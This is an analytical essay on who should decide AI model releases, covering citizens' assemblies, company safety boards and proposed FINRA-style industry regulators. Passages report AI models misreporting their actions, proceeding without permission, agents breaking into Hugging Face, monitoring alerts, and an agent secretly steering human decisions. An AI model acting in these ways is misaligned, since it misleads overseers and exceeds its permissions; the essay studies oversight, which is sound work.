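Governments have given randomly chosen citizens harder tasks than any AI company has. After the yellow vest protests against a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron asked a convention of 150 people how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The organisers recruited members by calling random phone numbers, and matched them to the population by sex, age, education, occupation, region and type of town. The convention met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. Experts briefed the members, and lawyers helped them turn their ideas into legal texts.

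The convention produced 149 proposals. Macron had promised that they would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He rejected three straight away, including a 4% tax on large dividends, and the government and parliament weakened many others. The convention wanted to end domestic flights where a train takes less than four hours, for example, but the law set the limit at two and a half. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its treatment of their work.

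*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a blog post in favour of citizens' assemblies, reports that more than 60% of the proposals are now in policy. Critics have given far lower figures. Much of the gap depends on whether weakened proposals count, and the assembly members' own rating suggests that they would not have counted many of the weakened ones.

The convention is good evidence that ordinary people can produce detailed policy on a technical subject. It also shows how an assembly that was promised an almost binding decision can end up only giving advice. An AI company could reduce an assembly's role in the same way by accepting its standard and then loosening one of the numerical limits in it.

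### Should people drawn by lot write policy?

Some supporters of sortition would take lawmaking away from elected politicians like those who weakened the French proposals. In *Against Elections* (2014), the philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that voters know too little about what their representatives do to hold them to account, so powerful interests can capture those representatives. He would replace elected parliaments with single-issue legislatures, each with about 300 people drawn by lot and responsible for a subject such as health or agriculture. Members would serve for three years, and would hear from experts and consult the public before making law.

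Landemore's *Open Democracy* (2020) defends legislation by randomly selected citizens. She thinks elections favour people who are confident, well connected or rich, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance of power. She also thinks a varied group can solve problems better than a group of abler people who think alike. On this view, a nurse, a farmer and a shopkeeper might see dangers in an AI model that a group of engineers would miss.

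Bagg shares the worry about capture but thinks these legislatures would make it worse. He argues that legislation has no fixed limits, that every law competes with others for money and attention, and that a newcomer, however capable, would need years of training to form independent views on all of it. Members who stayed that long would acquire careers, factions and friends in politics, much as elected politicians do, while those who left sooner would depend on the people who brief them and set their agenda. Those people would be among the most powerful in the country, and lobbyists would try to win them over.

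Members of Guerrero's single-issue legislatures need less training, but Bagg replies that someone must still decide which issues matter most and where one ends and another begins. Heron 2 could fall under the legislature for technology, health or defence, and each might decide differently.

The French convention gives Bagg some support. Its organisers divided the members into five groups, on housing, food, transport, consumption and work. A general carbon tax fits none of these topics, and the convention did not propose one, though that may be because a fuel tax had just caused months of protest. The dividend tax suggests that the members were hardly doing what the government wanted, but Bagg is concerned about anyone who can steer an assembly, not only governments.

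Bagg would instead use randomly selected citizens as "oversight juries" to check officials for capture. A jury would sit for a few days or weeks and answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether officials had favoured a company over a clearly defined public interest when they approved a merger. Advocates for each side would present the evidence openly, so the jurors would not rely on a supposedly neutral teacher. Depending on the law, the jury could overturn the decision or send it for further review.

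A company cannot influence who sits on such a jury, and it cannot sway jurors by hinting at future jobs, because they have no careers in its industry to protect. Jurors are also less likely to share the assumptions of people who have spent their lives in government. The company could still offer bribes, but police can detect those more easily than hints about jobs.

Bagg's most serious worry about his proposal is that another body with a veto will obstruct useful reforms. A jury that could overturn approvals of AI releases but not refusals would prevent some false approvals and cause some false rejections. It would make sense mainly for releases where a false approval would do much more harm than a false rejection.

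Bagg's argument and Landemore's conflict less in practice than in theory. Bagg reads the Irish citizens' assemblies, which helped bring about same-sex marriage and legal abortion, as a form of oversight. The assemblies judged concrete questions that others had raised rather than inventing a programme of government. How well an assembly performs may therefore depend more on how narrow its question is than on whether anyone calls the result a law.

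### Short deadlines and secret evidence

Even when the question is narrow, using assemblies to judge AI models faces two practical obstacles: how long they take and how many people they need. The French convention took about nine months and the European panel three, while Sahoo and Chhawacharia allow 15 to 30 days for consultation on a release and list the gap between fast AI development and slow deliberation as an unsolved problem. If four companies each released three models a year and every review took nine months, nine assemblies would have to sit at the same time, which at 150 members each would require 1,350 people.

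A standing assembly could work faster because its members would already be trained. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* points out that panels can reconvene quickly, and under Frazier's plan a government testing centre could recall the council whenever new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. But members who serve for two years are easier to find, flatter and recruit than jurors who serve for two weeks, so a standing assembly would lose some of the independence that makes a lottery attractive.

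Keeping evidence secret is a harder problem. The most important evidence about Heron 2 would be a list of unrepaired flaws in hospital software, along with the programs that exploit them. If each person who saw it had a 0.5% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of a leak would be about 4% for a board of nine and 53% for an assembly of 150. Giving seats to stakeholders would not help, since some delegates would work for the company's competitors.

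The organisers could give members a summary without the dangerous details, as American courts sometimes do with classified evidence. The members would then have to trust the expert who wrote it. If they read only that the model "found serious flaws in some systems", they can do little more than accept or reject the expert's opinion of how serious the flaws are. The expert could give that opinion to a small board much sooner.

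### Setting the level of acceptable risk

Limited time and the need for secrecy are smaller obstacles when an assembly sets the standard for a whole class of models. The assembly can start long before any company has a model to release. Its members can decide how much danger to hospitals they would accept in return for faster software repairs without knowing which hospital has which flaw. They could also decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. If the limit on a risk were 5% and experts estimated the risk at 2% to 10%, a model would fail under a rule that the upper estimate must be below the limit, and the experts would not have to choose on the public's behalf.

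However, acceptable risk is the kind of open-ended question that Bagg would not give to people drawn by lot. It involves trade-offs between health, security and economic growth, and many people find it hard to compare a 1% danger with a 5% one. Whoever writes the options could also steer the result. If members tend to settle on the middle option, they may choose a limit of 5% when offered 1%, 5% and 10%, but 10% when offered 5%, 10% and 20%.

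One remedy is to combine the two kinds of assembly. Hospitals, developers and security firms could each draft a complete standard and argue for it before citizens drawn by lot, who would choose one. Each group would have a reason to expose weaknesses in the others' drafts, and none could block the result as FSC's chambers can. Terrill Bouricius, another supporter of sortition, has likewise proposed dividing lawmaking among several bodies. The groups with the best lawyers would still have an advantage, so the organisers might have to pay advocates to represent people who have no organisation.

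Citizens could also have a role in individual releases if they were asked to judge the people who approved the model. A jury of the kind Bagg describes could reasonably judge whether the experts ignored the published standard after the company offered two of them jobs, though it would be poorly placed to judge whether Heron 2 can break into a hospital's computer systems. The evidence about the experts would be emails, contracts and minutes of meetings, which are much safer to show to a jury than a working attack.

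## Boards and committees inside AI companies

Most of the experts such a jury would judge work for the company that built the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon all set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A capability threshold is a level of ability, for example in designing biological weapons, at which a company promises to add safeguards. The five companies differ in who decides whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

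### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, separates advising on a release from deciding on it. Staff test each new frontier model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from several parts of the company. If the model reaches a "High" level in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement, the group assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose different conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk.

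The group would fail most of Madison's tests for an independent office. Leadership appoints its chair and members, who serve one-year terms that leadership can renew. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" a release. But the group makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. Employees can also ask for a summary of its recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so a chief executive who overruled the group could not easily hide this from staff.

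OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision to release a model or, as the power is written, to hold one back. The board's Safety and Security Committee has overseen major releases since 2024, according to OpenAI (2025). The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee then had four members. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped or changed a release.

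For Europe, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the most serious risks, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). The company's lawyers manage changes to the framework and present important ones to both boards for oversight. Management therefore keeps much of the control over the standard that others will use to judge its models.

### Anthropic's officer and trust

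Under the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model has reached a threshold, whether its safeguards are sufficient and whether to deploy it. Before deploying a model, they send their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If both must agree, the officer can in practice block a deployment, at least until the company replaces him.

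Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in 2023, is a group of people with no financial stake in the company. It began with five trustees, serving one-year terms and choosing their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors, rising over time to a majority. The trustees cannot veto a release. They can only choose directors who might overrule or dismiss the chief executive, which is a slow way to stop an imminent launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

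### Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon

The other three companies' frameworks left approval with management. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 named three internal councils that might approve the response when a model neared a threshold. Under Meta's framework of the same month, a leadership team decided whether to approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. At Amazon, a report that a model had crossed a threshold went to the senior vice-president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then made the final decision.

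| Company | Body | Size | Grade of power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Unspecified | Advice |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate | 1 | Final decision, which the board can reverse |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | 4 in 2025 | Stop authority |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | 2 | Final decision |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | 5 at first | None directly; elects directors |
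| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Unspecified | Approval of the safety response |
| Meta | Leadership team | Unspecified | Final decision, with conditions |
| Amazon | Senior leaders | Unspecified | Final decision |

Any company's directors can in principle overrule its managers. But OpenAI's committee is the only body in the table that sits outside management and has explicit power to stop a particular release. Whether it would use that power against the chief executive's wishes is unknown.

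### Designing an ethics board

Companies could create a board specifically to check release decisions. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the main choices: the board's responsibilities, legal form, membership, voting rules and resources, and whether its decisions bind the company.

An external board is a separate legal entity, perhaps a nonprofit, that has a contract with the company. Its independence depends on that contract, which determines who pays the board and what it may see. An internal board can get information more easily, but its members may have to criticise their own managers. As with any committee, a board of fifteen can cover more fields than a board of five, such as biology, security and law, but is harder to convene at a day's notice.

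A board with binding powers might veto or delay a release. A board without them has to persuade the directors because, as Schuett and colleagues note, it usually cannot force them to act. They also warn that an extra check can make the earlier ones worse. If testers expect the board to catch mistakes, they may test less carefully, which is dangerous when part-time board members can do little more than read the testers' report.

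Two cases show how quickly a badly designed board can fail. Google closed its external advisory council one week after announcing it because of objections to some of the members. Axon, which makes Tasers, had had an ethics board for three years when it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. Nine of the eleven members resigned. Resignations can embarrass a company, but they also remove the board members most willing to object.

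From 2021, a joint Deployment Safety Board set up by Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed powerful OpenAI models before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, revealed this to The New York Times in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his directors the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when one director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

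OpenAI's 2025 framework gives the joint board no role in releases. The board's history suggests that a right to approve releases has little effect if engineers can launch without approval. A company could fix this by programming its systems to block customer access to a new model until the board has entered its approval. The board could also report its approvals directly to the company's directors instead of through the chief executive.

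### How outside raters scored the companies

Most written procedures are much vaguer than OpenAI's. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a score, quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion.

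Total scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance, which covers who decides and who checks them, was 20%. The raters calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they may need new methods to analyse risk better.

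Independent oversight was the weakest area. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior officer responsible for risk, three other companies scored 25%, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, in which staff independent of a project check whether it followed the rules. Most frameworks were also unclear about who had the final decision or a veto.

These scores measure written promises, so a company would score well for a good document that nobody follows and badly for careful habits it hasn't written down. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. The ratings are also a year old, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since published new rules.

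### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 one of these procedures ended in a refusal, which outsiders rarely get to see. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but decided against it. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carried the Wall Street Journal's report. But it was also more deceptive, sometimes misreporting which actions it had taken, and more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, the day of the report.

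Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", according to The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. She did not say who decided to shelve it. Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group would make a recommendation and the chief executive would decide. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a looser arrangement in which such judgments "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, under the board committee's oversight. It is not publicly known whether the advisory group or the board committee considered the model.

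Most of the evidence is not public. The Journal's report did not identify the two evaluations on which the model did worse, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* pointed out. Without the scores and the pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether the model narrowly missed a standard that OpenAI had fixed in advance or whether executives made a judgment after seeing the results. OpenAI's framework does not answer this question, because its thresholds concern dangerous abilities and it treats honesty mainly as one of several possible safeguards, with no published limit on deception.

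OpenAI released the earlier GPT-6 Astra despite its level of danger but stopped its successor's release because of the successor's conduct, which makes the standard harder to infer. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in hacking, the highest in the framework, and OpenAI released it after adding stronger protections. In April 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached it, and eleven days later it was still promising the update in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

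The decision is evidence that a company can hold back its own product, even one day before its developer conference. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and another unreliable agent could have driven customers away. The company expected its later models to be more capable anyway, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A harder test would be whether a company holds back a model that customers love, that rivals are about to match, and that endangers only people who would never buy it.

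Jain's own position is another reason for caution. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, she had become interim head of safety after Johannes Heidecke left, in a reorganisation that put the safety department under the vice-president for research and safety. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that this would involve safety engineers much earlier in decisions about models and launches. That is probably true, and early advice is often easier to follow than a late veto. But the head of safety now reports to someone who is also responsible for research progress.

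### Staff doubts and abandoned promises

Employees may know about dangers that the board never hears about. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The article does not show how common these views are. Six days later Anthropic announced its pause on general releases of new advanced models, though no public evidence shows that employees' doubts caused it.

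Nine months earlier, in the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic had given up its promise to make such pauses unilaterally. Earlier versions had committed it to stop training or deploying a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The company argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

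OpenAI's framework contains a milder form of the same idea. If a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first determine that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk and announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the rival.

Whether Anthropic was right depends on how much harm a pause would prevent. A pause by one company prevents little if three rivals would sell an equally dangerous model within a month, but a lot if they are a year behind or would stop once another company did. Every developer can argue that its rivals would go ahead anyway, so this argument supports a common rule, perhaps from an industry-wide board, better than it supports leaving each company free to decide. Anthropic did pause in November without having promised to, but executives can end a voluntary pause whenever they like.

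### Knowledge, speed and commercial interest

Internal authority is strong because the staff have worked with the model for months. They know which tests failed for trivial reasons and which results surprised them. Outside evaluators who work inside the company could learn some of this, but they would start later.

Insiders can also act faster than outside boards. Under rules OpenAI described in August, its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In one incident the company disclosed in September, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. That response was slow for a computer attack,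 but much faster than any outside board could meet.

Companies have also given up substantial training time and computing power to control their models. In August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

The case against internal authority is that a company keeps most of the profit from a release but bears only part of the harm. Suppose that releasing Heron 2 three months early would earn its developer $300 million and give customers another $300 million in benefits, but would carry a 2% chance of leading to attacks that cost hospitals and patients $50 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, which exceeds the $600 million in benefits, so the release is a bad idea. But if the company could never pay more than $5 billion in damages,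 its own expected cost is only $100 million, and a careful, well-informed company that cared only about money would release the model.

More knowledge would not change that decision, because the company in the example already knows the odds. Competition makes the temptation stronger. Schuett and colleagues mention that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced it would "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. To counter this pressure, Delaware's terms for OpenAI require the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety. That helps if the directors are sincere, but outsiders never see the discussion, so they cannot check the directors' motives.

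Speed matters most for an emergency stop. Approving a release is rarely as urgent, and a week's delay usually costs money without putting lives at risk. The case for relying on insiders is therefore strongest for gathering evidence and ordering emergency stops, and weakest for final approval of a model that could do great harm to people outside the company.

### Keeping the decision in human hands

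Even internal approval assumes that people make the decision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers are passing research work to AI agents, then the review of that work, and perhaps soon the decisions. Senior people, such as chief executives, Responsible Scaling Officers and safety committees, still make release decisions, but AI agents already summarise, filter and analyse the test results those people rely on. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them.

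A committee may approve a release on the basis of a summary that no human has checked. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had secretly been told to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. An agent biased towards release could similarly sway a committee by writing its briefing, even without a vote.

A November 2026 proposal called for companies to disclose which go/no-go decisions they reserve for humans, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model or shutting one down. Anthropic was considering a requirement of this kind but had not said which decisions it would cover. Under the proposal, companies would also report every case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision. The government's AI standards centre would develop the reporting rules, and independent assessors would check the companies' answers.

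A list alone would not prevent people from approving whatever an agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing for this by slipping deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents into the process and counting how many the human decision-makers reject. American airport security uses a similar method, projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. But a release committee may see only a dozen models a year, compared with the thousands of bags screeners see. If a company planted three flawed proposals, a committee that catches only 60% of such proposals on average would still catch all three about 22% of the time. Practice cases based on earlier models would give a larger sample, although people tend to be more alert when they suspect a test.

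## Proposed expert boards for the whole industry

A company's release committee can hold back only that company's models. In 2026 several people proposed a single expert body to test the frontier models of every developer selling in the United States. They based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. An industry funds this kind of organisation, which sets and enforces rules for the industry under government supervision.

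### How FINRA works

Every brokerage firm has to join FINRA before it can trade securities. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). When FINRA makes a minor change to its rules, the change takes effect on publication and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. FINRA also inspects its 3,000 or so members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

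*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with any member firm. The firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms, so the largest firms cannot take all seven.

The SEC can add to or delete FINRA's rules and enforce the law itself. Congress gave it much of this power in 1975, after gaps had appeared in the industry's policing of itself. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, considers some of that shift justified because expulsion from FINRA can amount to expulsion from the whole securities industry. A similar body for AI would therefore probably leave the government with more power than the original plan gave it.

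### FINRA's record

FINRA and its predecessor improved mostly after scandals. In 1994 two economists showed that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit margins wide, and the SEC responded by requiring more public members on the governing board. FINRA created an office for whistleblowers after Bernie Madoff's fraud. An AI board could not count on learning this way, since the first disaster might be the one it was set up to prevent.

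Critics also think FINRA is too gentle with large firms. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply (Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, though the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so its count may be high, but labelling no firms in a whole year still suggests leniency.

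### Three proposals and a White House draft

Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, published his proposal in April. He wanted the law to require every frontier developer to join one organisation and obey its rules, so that no company would fall behind its rivals by being careful. Anthropic had cited this worry when it dropped its promise to pause. Thomas suggested using the Frontier Model Forum, a safety association that most leading developers had already joined.

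On 25 June Google followed with *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. A federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would supervise the FARO, and its board would combine independent directors and industry representatives. At first, professional auditors would check once a year whether each company had followed its own safety framework, and the company would attest before a major release that it had done so. A company with weak rules could pass such an audit easily. Audits of the models themselves would not be required until the FARO had adopted technical standards.

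Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan on 14 July. Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a similar one, with a regulator that would report to the SEC. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the White House chief of staff was reviewing this second plan and that President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan would have let Wall Street firms, which feared AI-assisted hacking, set safety standards jointly with the AI companies. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described it as unclear what tests the regulator would use and who would pay for them.

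### Hassabis's design, step by step

In his essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but he gives no number of seats. In an Axios interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he added that most members should be independent, and that they should include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Thomas disagrees about the prizewinners. In his design, the staff run the tests and the board approves rules and settles disputes, so board members need judgment and a readiness to challenge executives more than scientific distinction. Which of them is right depends on whether the board reads the test results itself, which Hassabis does not specify.

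Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and would compete with AI companies for staff. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, so employing a hundred would cost about $100 million a year, excluding the cost of testing.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above set thresholds would count as frontier, whether its weights were open or closed and whatever country it came from. Models below the thresholds would be exempt. Google and Thomas would start with a simpler rule, covering developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and later replace it with a test of ability. Training compute is easier to measure than ability, but an efficiently trained model could be dangerous and still fall below the compute threshold. Benchmarks avoid that problem, but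 a developer could train a model to score just under the benchmark threshold.

Hassabis proposes that developers at first share their frontier models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Kahn describes this as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger rule. Hassabis's wording makes 30 days the maximum, so a company that shared its model three days before release would comply.

The testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other fields, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with national security matters. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months. It would consult the developers when writing them at first, but later write them on its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass.

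Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis thinks this requirement could follow quickly, but he sets no date and does not say who would decide whether the tests were good enough. If the board decided, its industry members would vote on when testing became mandatory for their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a clear and precise plan for making it mandatory.

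Suppose a company submits Heron 2 on 1 March and plans to launch it on 31 March. On 20 March the testers find that it can break into most hospital networks. In the voluntary phase, the company could still launch on time. In the mandatory phase, Heron 2 would fail and stay off the American market, and Hassabis describes no way to approve it for hospital security teams alone. The company could keep using it internally, because the requirement applies only to models it deploys in the market. Thomas would test internal models too.

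### The powers Hassabis leaves unassigned

Hassabis wrote a short essay, not a draft law, and he does not assign several of the nine decision rights to anyone. Thomas's July article fills most of these gaps.

| Power | Hassabis | Thomas |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The standards body | Staff draft it, the board approves it, and the government supervisor approves or edits it |
| Gathering evidence | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | The organisation's examiners |
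| Judging the evidence | The body; board or staff unspecified | Examiners, with the board settling disputes |
| Attaching conditions | Unassigned | The organisation can order extra tests or closer monitoring |
| Hearing appeals | Unassigned | The board, then the supervisor, then a federal court |
| Suspending a released model | Unassigned; developers "work with" the body on serious flaws | Mainly the supervisor |
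| Ordering a slowdown | The body could coordinate one "if deemed necessary"; by whom is unspecified | Not discussed |
| Removing board members | Unassigned | Only the board itself |

The most serious gap concerns emergencies. If criminals found a way round Heron 2's safeguards a week after it passed, the body would have no stated power to suspend the model while the company worked to fix them.

Thomas would not let the government remove governors, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He would also give governors staggered terms of more than four years, so that no president could replace the whole board at once. But if only the board can remove its governors, it may protect one who has grown too close to a developer. The SEC can remove a FINRA governor who has wilfully broken the law or abused the position, and a similar power would be a sensible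 addition to Thomas's design.

### From a federal regulator to a private one

The White House plan stalled over the summer. Officials had drafted an executive order, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules, according to a Chinese account of reporting by The Information (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it went further.

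On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. By late September the companies had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would support outside testing before releases, set rules for reporting accidents and certify auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself, and its enforcement powers were unknown.

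The White House accord of 29 September names no auditors, sets no deadlines and attaches no consequences to breaking it, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August to spend more time on policy. He was still calling for international standards on 4 December, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), but the three companies had not announced a launch.

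Thomas's argument depends on compulsory membership and a government supervisor, and a private body would have neither. Meta could decline to join, and Zuckerberg has argued that each company should answer for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Competitors who agree to delay their products also risk breaking antitrust law. Thomas wants Congress to make an exception for safety, and suggests that the president could meanwhile use the Defense Production Act to protect a voluntary agreement.

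Giving such a body the force of law raises a different legal problem. American courts do not let private organisations make binding rules without government approval, a restriction similar to Locke's objection to legislators handing their power to others. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, but courts have so far not gone that far. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected that FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, and FINRA changed its rules. In April 2026 a district court rejected a broader challenge (Washington Examiner, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*). An AI regulator could probably survive in court if a government agency reviewed its most severe penalties before they took effect, though this would make it slower to shut out a reckless developer.

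### Industry money

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares industry funding to the way banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' products before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

The comparison with rating agencies fits some designs better than others. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another, so the agencies had a reason to please their customers. A broker who dislikes FINRA can't switch to a competitor. The private body that the three companies are planning is closer to the rating agencies, because a member that dislikes a result can leave and stop funding it. If four companies each paid a quarter of a $400 million budget, any of them could threaten to withdraw $100 million.

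Thomas would fund the regulator through a charge on companies that sell computing power, with a legal minimum and maximum. These companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single AI developer could threaten the budget. Google also sells computing power, but it could not withhold a payment the law required.

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work instead. Defining what counts as safe would be paid for only with money from outside the industry. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would run the tests. Each company would sign a multi-year contract guaranteeing both its funding and access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This protects the standard better than Thomas's charge does, but somebody must find the outside money every year, and Thomas distrusts Congress as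 a source because congressional funding is unstable.

Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, draws on finance to argue that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, 2026).

### How independent members drift towards industry

A board can formally keep a majority of public members after some of them have stopped representing the public. Nguyen and colleagues call this "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest change and the board's attention moves away from the public's priorities. A professor might join as an independent expert, then take a research grant from a developer, then hope for a job there.

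With FINRA's numbers, if all ten industry governors vote together, they need one public governor to tie the vote at 11 to 11 and two to win it. Thomas recommends that independent members outnumber industry members by only two or three, so industry would also win there if two independent members sided with it. Thomas points out that AI companies are rivals, so their governors would sometimes vote against one another. They are least likely to do so on a rule that would cost them all money.

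Thomas's main safeguard is how new independent members are chosen. A committee with an independent majority would propose them, and each would need the support of most industry governors as well as most independent ones, because he wants members the industry respects. But five of the ten industry governors could keep out any critic by withholding their votes, and if they left three of the twelve independent seats empty, industry would hold a majority of 10 to 9. It would be safer to let the government supervisor fill any seat left vacant for a few months, even though this gives politicians more influence.

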